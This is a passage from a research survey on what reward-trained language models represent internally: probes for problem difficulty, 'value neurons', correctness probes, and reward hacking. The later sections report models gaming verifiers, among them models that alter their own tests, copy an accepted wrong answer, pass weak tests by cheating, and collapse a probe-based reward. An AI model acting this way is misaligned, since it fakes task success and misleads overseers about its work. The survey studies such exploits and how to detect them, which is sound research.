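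Adding multiples of the direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also changed the model's behaviour. Moving the activations towards "easy" raised accuracy on MATH500 at every level of difficulty, and the largest edit helped most. Moving them towards "hard" generally lowered accuracy, although a small edit raised it on hard problems. The unedited model sometimes repeated one word until it reached the length limit, whereas the model edited towards "easy" wrote shorter answers and more Python code.

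The edit therefore changed how the model worked, and Lugoloobi and Russell note that GRPO also increased the model's use of code. But it's unclear whether the edit acted through an estimate of difficulty, because they report no edits in random directions for comparison, and any edit that stopped the repetition would have raised accuracy.

### Neurons that predict success

Difficulty is a property of the problem, while value also depends on the model's ability and on what it has written so far. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for representations of value in individual neurons, which they define as single coordinates of a layer's activations.

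Their reason for expecting value there comes from a formula for the optimal policy under an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$:

$$\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal value with the entropy bonus included. A good policy depends on values, so a capable model may encode them. Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation and not as a proof, and the formula does leave a gap. If two possible next words are worth 0.9 and 0.8, and $\tau=0.1$, the policy picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. It does exactly the same if they are worth 0.2 and 0.1. The policy fixes the differences between values but not their level, so a network could choose words perfectly without representing how likely it is to succeed.

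The formula better supports a different variable, the temporal-difference error. When a model adds a word, the next state is the text so far plus that word. With no discounting and no reward before the end, $Q^*(s,a)$ equals the value of that next state. The log-probability of the word is then proportional to the change in value it causes, which is the temporal-difference error. Xu and colleagues also looked for this error.

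To find the value neurons, researchers trained a small nonlinear probe on one layer at a time, using temporal-difference learning and a final reward of 1 for a right answer. They ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success almost as well with only 1 per cent of the neurons, about 36 in a model with 7 billion parameters.

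Before the model began its answer, the value neurons' predictions were modestly better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks (guessing gives 0.5). A linear probe on the whole layer scored 0.60, and question length scored 0.62. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Much of what the neurons predict could therefore come from superficial features of the question. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the predictions could use everything the model had written.

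Xu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR and set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero. They compared this with zeroing 1 per cent of neurons chosen in other ways. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, averaged over four layers. The intact model scored 75.2 per cent.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
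| Neurons from a probe for the next word | 76.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for ranking importance | 65.8% |

On two tests of factual recall, removing value neurons from one layer changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward. But a factual answer takes a few words and a solution to a mathematics problem takes hundreds, so the effects of any damage can accumulate more in the solution. The ablation shows that the model needs these neurons for reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model needs them because they carry value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mention that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. A more specific test would raise or lower the decoded value and check for an effect that value should have, such as a change in the model's stated confidence.

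Xu and colleagues found the neurons for temporal-difference errors through a similar search. They estimated the chance of success at each paragraph break by letting the model finish the answer several times, then trained probes to predict large changes in that chance. Averaged across all layers, the rank correlation between the predictions and the estimated changes was 0.28. Using the best layer's probe to choose between candidate paragraphs still raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3 per cent, against 67.3 for the best alternative.

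Many of the value neurons were already there before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B and on two models that other groups had trained from it with RLVR. The published overlaps imply that each trained model shared about 44 per cent of its top 1 per cent of neurons with the original, where chance would give about 1 per cent. The two trained models shared less with each other, about 38 per cent. Xu and colleagues did not compare how well the neurons predict success before and after training, so RLVR could have made the estimate more or less accurate without changing which neurons carry it.

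Other work also suggests that a model can compute value-like variables for a task without reward training on that task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) found signs of temporal-difference learning inside Llama 3 70B as it solved reinforcement-learning problems from examples in its prompt. The model's weights did not change as it solved them, so it must already have had this ability.

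### Being right about an answer

After working through a problem, a model may also represent whether its answer is right. Training on outcomes could strengthen this signal or teach the model to produce rewarded answers even when it internally represents them as wrong. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford course. Their model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, played Countdown, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The reward was nearly binary, with 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 otherwise.

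After 100 steps of RLOO, the success rate of a language model that had already learned the format from worked examples rose from 28.6 to 53.5 per cent on a small test set. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted linear probes before and after this training to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. For probes at the point where the model finishes its reasoning and is about to answer, the AUROC on 406 new problems rose from 0.912 to 0.982. Probes at random points in the reasoning scored 0.562 both times, and probes on phrases such as "this works" got slightly worse.

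Outcome training made correctness easier to read at the end of the reasoning, but most of the direction existed before training. A probe fitted before training scored 0.953 on the trained model, higher than on the original model. More than half of the improvement appeared without refitting the probe. The trained model may have separated right from wrong more sharply along that existing direction, or it may simply have written reasoning that was easier to classify.

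Yeung and Ramaswamy also looked for suppressed knowledge. The model often gave several answers in a row, and in 490 cases it started with a correct equation and ended with a wrong one. The probe's average estimate of correctness was 0.86 at the first answer and 0.15 at the last. They take this as evidence against a hidden record of the right answer. But they had trained the probe to judge the answer that comes next, so it should give a wrong answer a low score whether or not the model still represents the earlier one. A direct test would be to fit a probe for the earlier answer at the later position.

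Editing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy compared with editing along random directions. With 97 cases per condition, the standard error of each difference was about 7 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The edit also came after the reasoning, when the model had usually settled on an equation, and shifting the activations toward "correct" would not by itself fix a wrong equation.

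They then used the probe's estimate as the reward in place of the verifier. When they started from the trained model, the average estimate rose to 0.99 while the true success rate fell from 57 to 32 per cent. In a second run, which started from the model before outcome training, every answer eventually included at least three stock features of careful reasoning, such as numbered steps, compared with 15 per cent of the original trained model's answers. The correlation between these features and correctness was 0.32 in the data used to fit the probe and almost zero after the second run. The probe's estimate therefore depended on style as well as correctness, even though its AUROC was 0.98.

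These results come from one small model on one puzzle. Yeung and Ramaswamy also found an AUROC of 0.974 in a trained model three times as large, but they did not repeat most of the other tests on it. Larger studies also provide evidence that models carry information about correctness once training is finished. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues in which a linear probe predicted reward nearly as well as a reward model, a separate network trained to score answers. The findings on value neurons at the end of an answer support the same conclusion. The binary-trained model of Damani and colleagues is a partial exception, since a probe of its last layer performed close to chance on one dataset.

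### Correct answers and answers that pass

In Countdown, the verifier accepts an equation if and only if it is correct, so a probe for correctness is also a probe for passing the check. Most verifiers are less exact. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that the reward for repairing real software comes from hidden tests, and passing them only approximates a correct repair. Training reinforces any answer that passes, whether or not it is correct. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a subtler case in logical reasoning, where trained models gave answers that met the verifier's criteria but did not provide the general rule the task asked for.

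*SimHack* (2026) makes the ambiguity explicit in the reward for a programming task:

$$r=0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}]+3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct or passes a weaker check}].$$

A correct program and one that only exploits the weaker check both earn a reward of 3.5. According to the theory of state abstraction, a network that only needs to predict reward may represent both programs the same way. If every training answer that passes is also correct, passing and correctness can't be told apart from the reward, just as the coin and the end of the level couldn't be told apart from the reward in CoinRun.

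Which kind of answer spreads depends on how often each one succeeds. Suppose the model tries the exploit with probability $\pi$ and otherwise tries to solve the problem. If the exploit passes with probability $e$ and honest attempts pass with probability $h$, the average push on the logit of $\pi$ is

$$\pi(1-\pi)(e-h).$$

With $h=0.10$, training eliminates an exploit that works 5 per cent of the time, but makes one that works half the time the dominant strategy. If the model never tries the exploit, $\pi$ is zero and training can't reinforce it.

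A small arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B illustrates this last case. The experimenter altered the verifier so that it also accepted one particular wrong number for each problem. GRPO had no effect on the model's use of this loophole until the prompt showed the wrong number and an example of copying it. The true success rate then fell from 64 per cent to zero within about five training steps.

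A linear probe on the activations over the answer separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, against 0.54 with shuffled labels. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every case, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, the probe scored only 0.565, so it detected copying in what the model had just written but did not predict it. When the verifier also required several lines of working, the model became more accurate instead of learning to fake them. The experiment therefore never produced an exploit that was hard to see in the text, which is where a probe would be most useful.

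*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) provides stronger evidence about what a model represents when it exploits a check. Wu and Tang used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems where the models could alter the tests. At first the models often tried this and failed. They went back to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded on these problems, and then found a version of the exploit that worked. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. As the formula suggests, the exploit took over sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to training. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to the exploit.

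Wu and Tang built their probe from pairs of sentences about other subjects, not from examples of the exploit. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, and the other described meeting its purpose. They averaged the difference between the activations for the two sentences across pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. Scores along this direction separated exploits from all other programs with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for wordiness, formality and coding style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

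These models therefore still represented exploits and honest solutions differently, even though both earned full reward. Pretraining had given them this distinction, and training didn't remove it, although the reward didn't require it. However, the result only covers text that the model had already written. A program that alters its own tests looks different from one that doesn't, so the direction might respond in the same way to such a program written by someone else.

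Wu and Tang also used the direction to change training. The table shows how often the resulting models exploited new problems when an exploit was available, and how often they solved new problems when no exploit was available.

| Change to training | Phi: exploited | Phi: solved | Llama: exploited | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Remove the shortcut component while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
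| Lower the reward if another language model suspects an exploit | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Lower the reward if the shortcut score is high | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Removing the component reduced exploitation, which is some evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but Wu and Tang do not report the effect of removing a random direction. The other language model was given only the text and did nearly as well as the internal score. As in the arithmetic experiment, most of what the activations revealed was also visible in the answer.

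An exploit that alters the tests is an extreme case. A program may also pass because the tests are weak, without anything in its text showing this. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured behaviour of this general kind on programming problems unlike those in training. After RLVR, 14 per cent of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers that passed the visible tests did so by cheating.

None of these experiments establishes whether a model's estimate of success tracks correctness or passing the check. To test this, researchers could fit a value probe on problems where the two always agree, then apply it to answers that pass without being correct. High scores would suggest that the probed variable tracks passing, and low scores that it tracks correctness. Researchers would also need to match the answers for length and style, since the Countdown probe responded to both.

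### The same model before and after training

Four of these studies compare a model's internals before and after reward training, and each one measures something different.

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and Russell | New probes at every step of one run | Human-rated difficulty as readable or more so, automated difficulty less so |
| Xu and colleagues | Positions of value neurons in an original model and two trained ones | Far more overlap than chance |
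| Yeung and Ramaswamy | New probes, and one old probe, around one run | Correctness easier to read with either |
| Wu and Tang | Concept directions taken separately from original and trained models | Almost identical, with a cosine of at least 0.99 |

The survey of 60 models, the ablation of value neurons, the probe by Damani and colleagues and the probe for copied answers all examine a model at a single stage of training, so they can show that a variable is present but not that training on the reward produced it.

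Even in a before-and-after comparison, a change in a network's output can be mistaken for a change in the network. Wu and Tang's shortcut scores rose during training as exploits became common, but the direction did not change. The original model might produce the same high scores on the same programs. Researchers can test this by running both versions on identical text.

The arithmetic experiment compared a model's activations on identical correct answers before and after training with an accurate verifier. Training changed the weights by only about 0.03 per cent, but the last layer's activations differed by about 25 per cent. Random weight changes of the same size had roughly a hundredth of that effect in the later layers. In the early and middle layers, a single direction accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the change in activations. Reward training therefore altered how the network processed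 the same words, in a small number of directions. The experimenter did not test whether any of those directions corresponded to difficulty, value or correctness.
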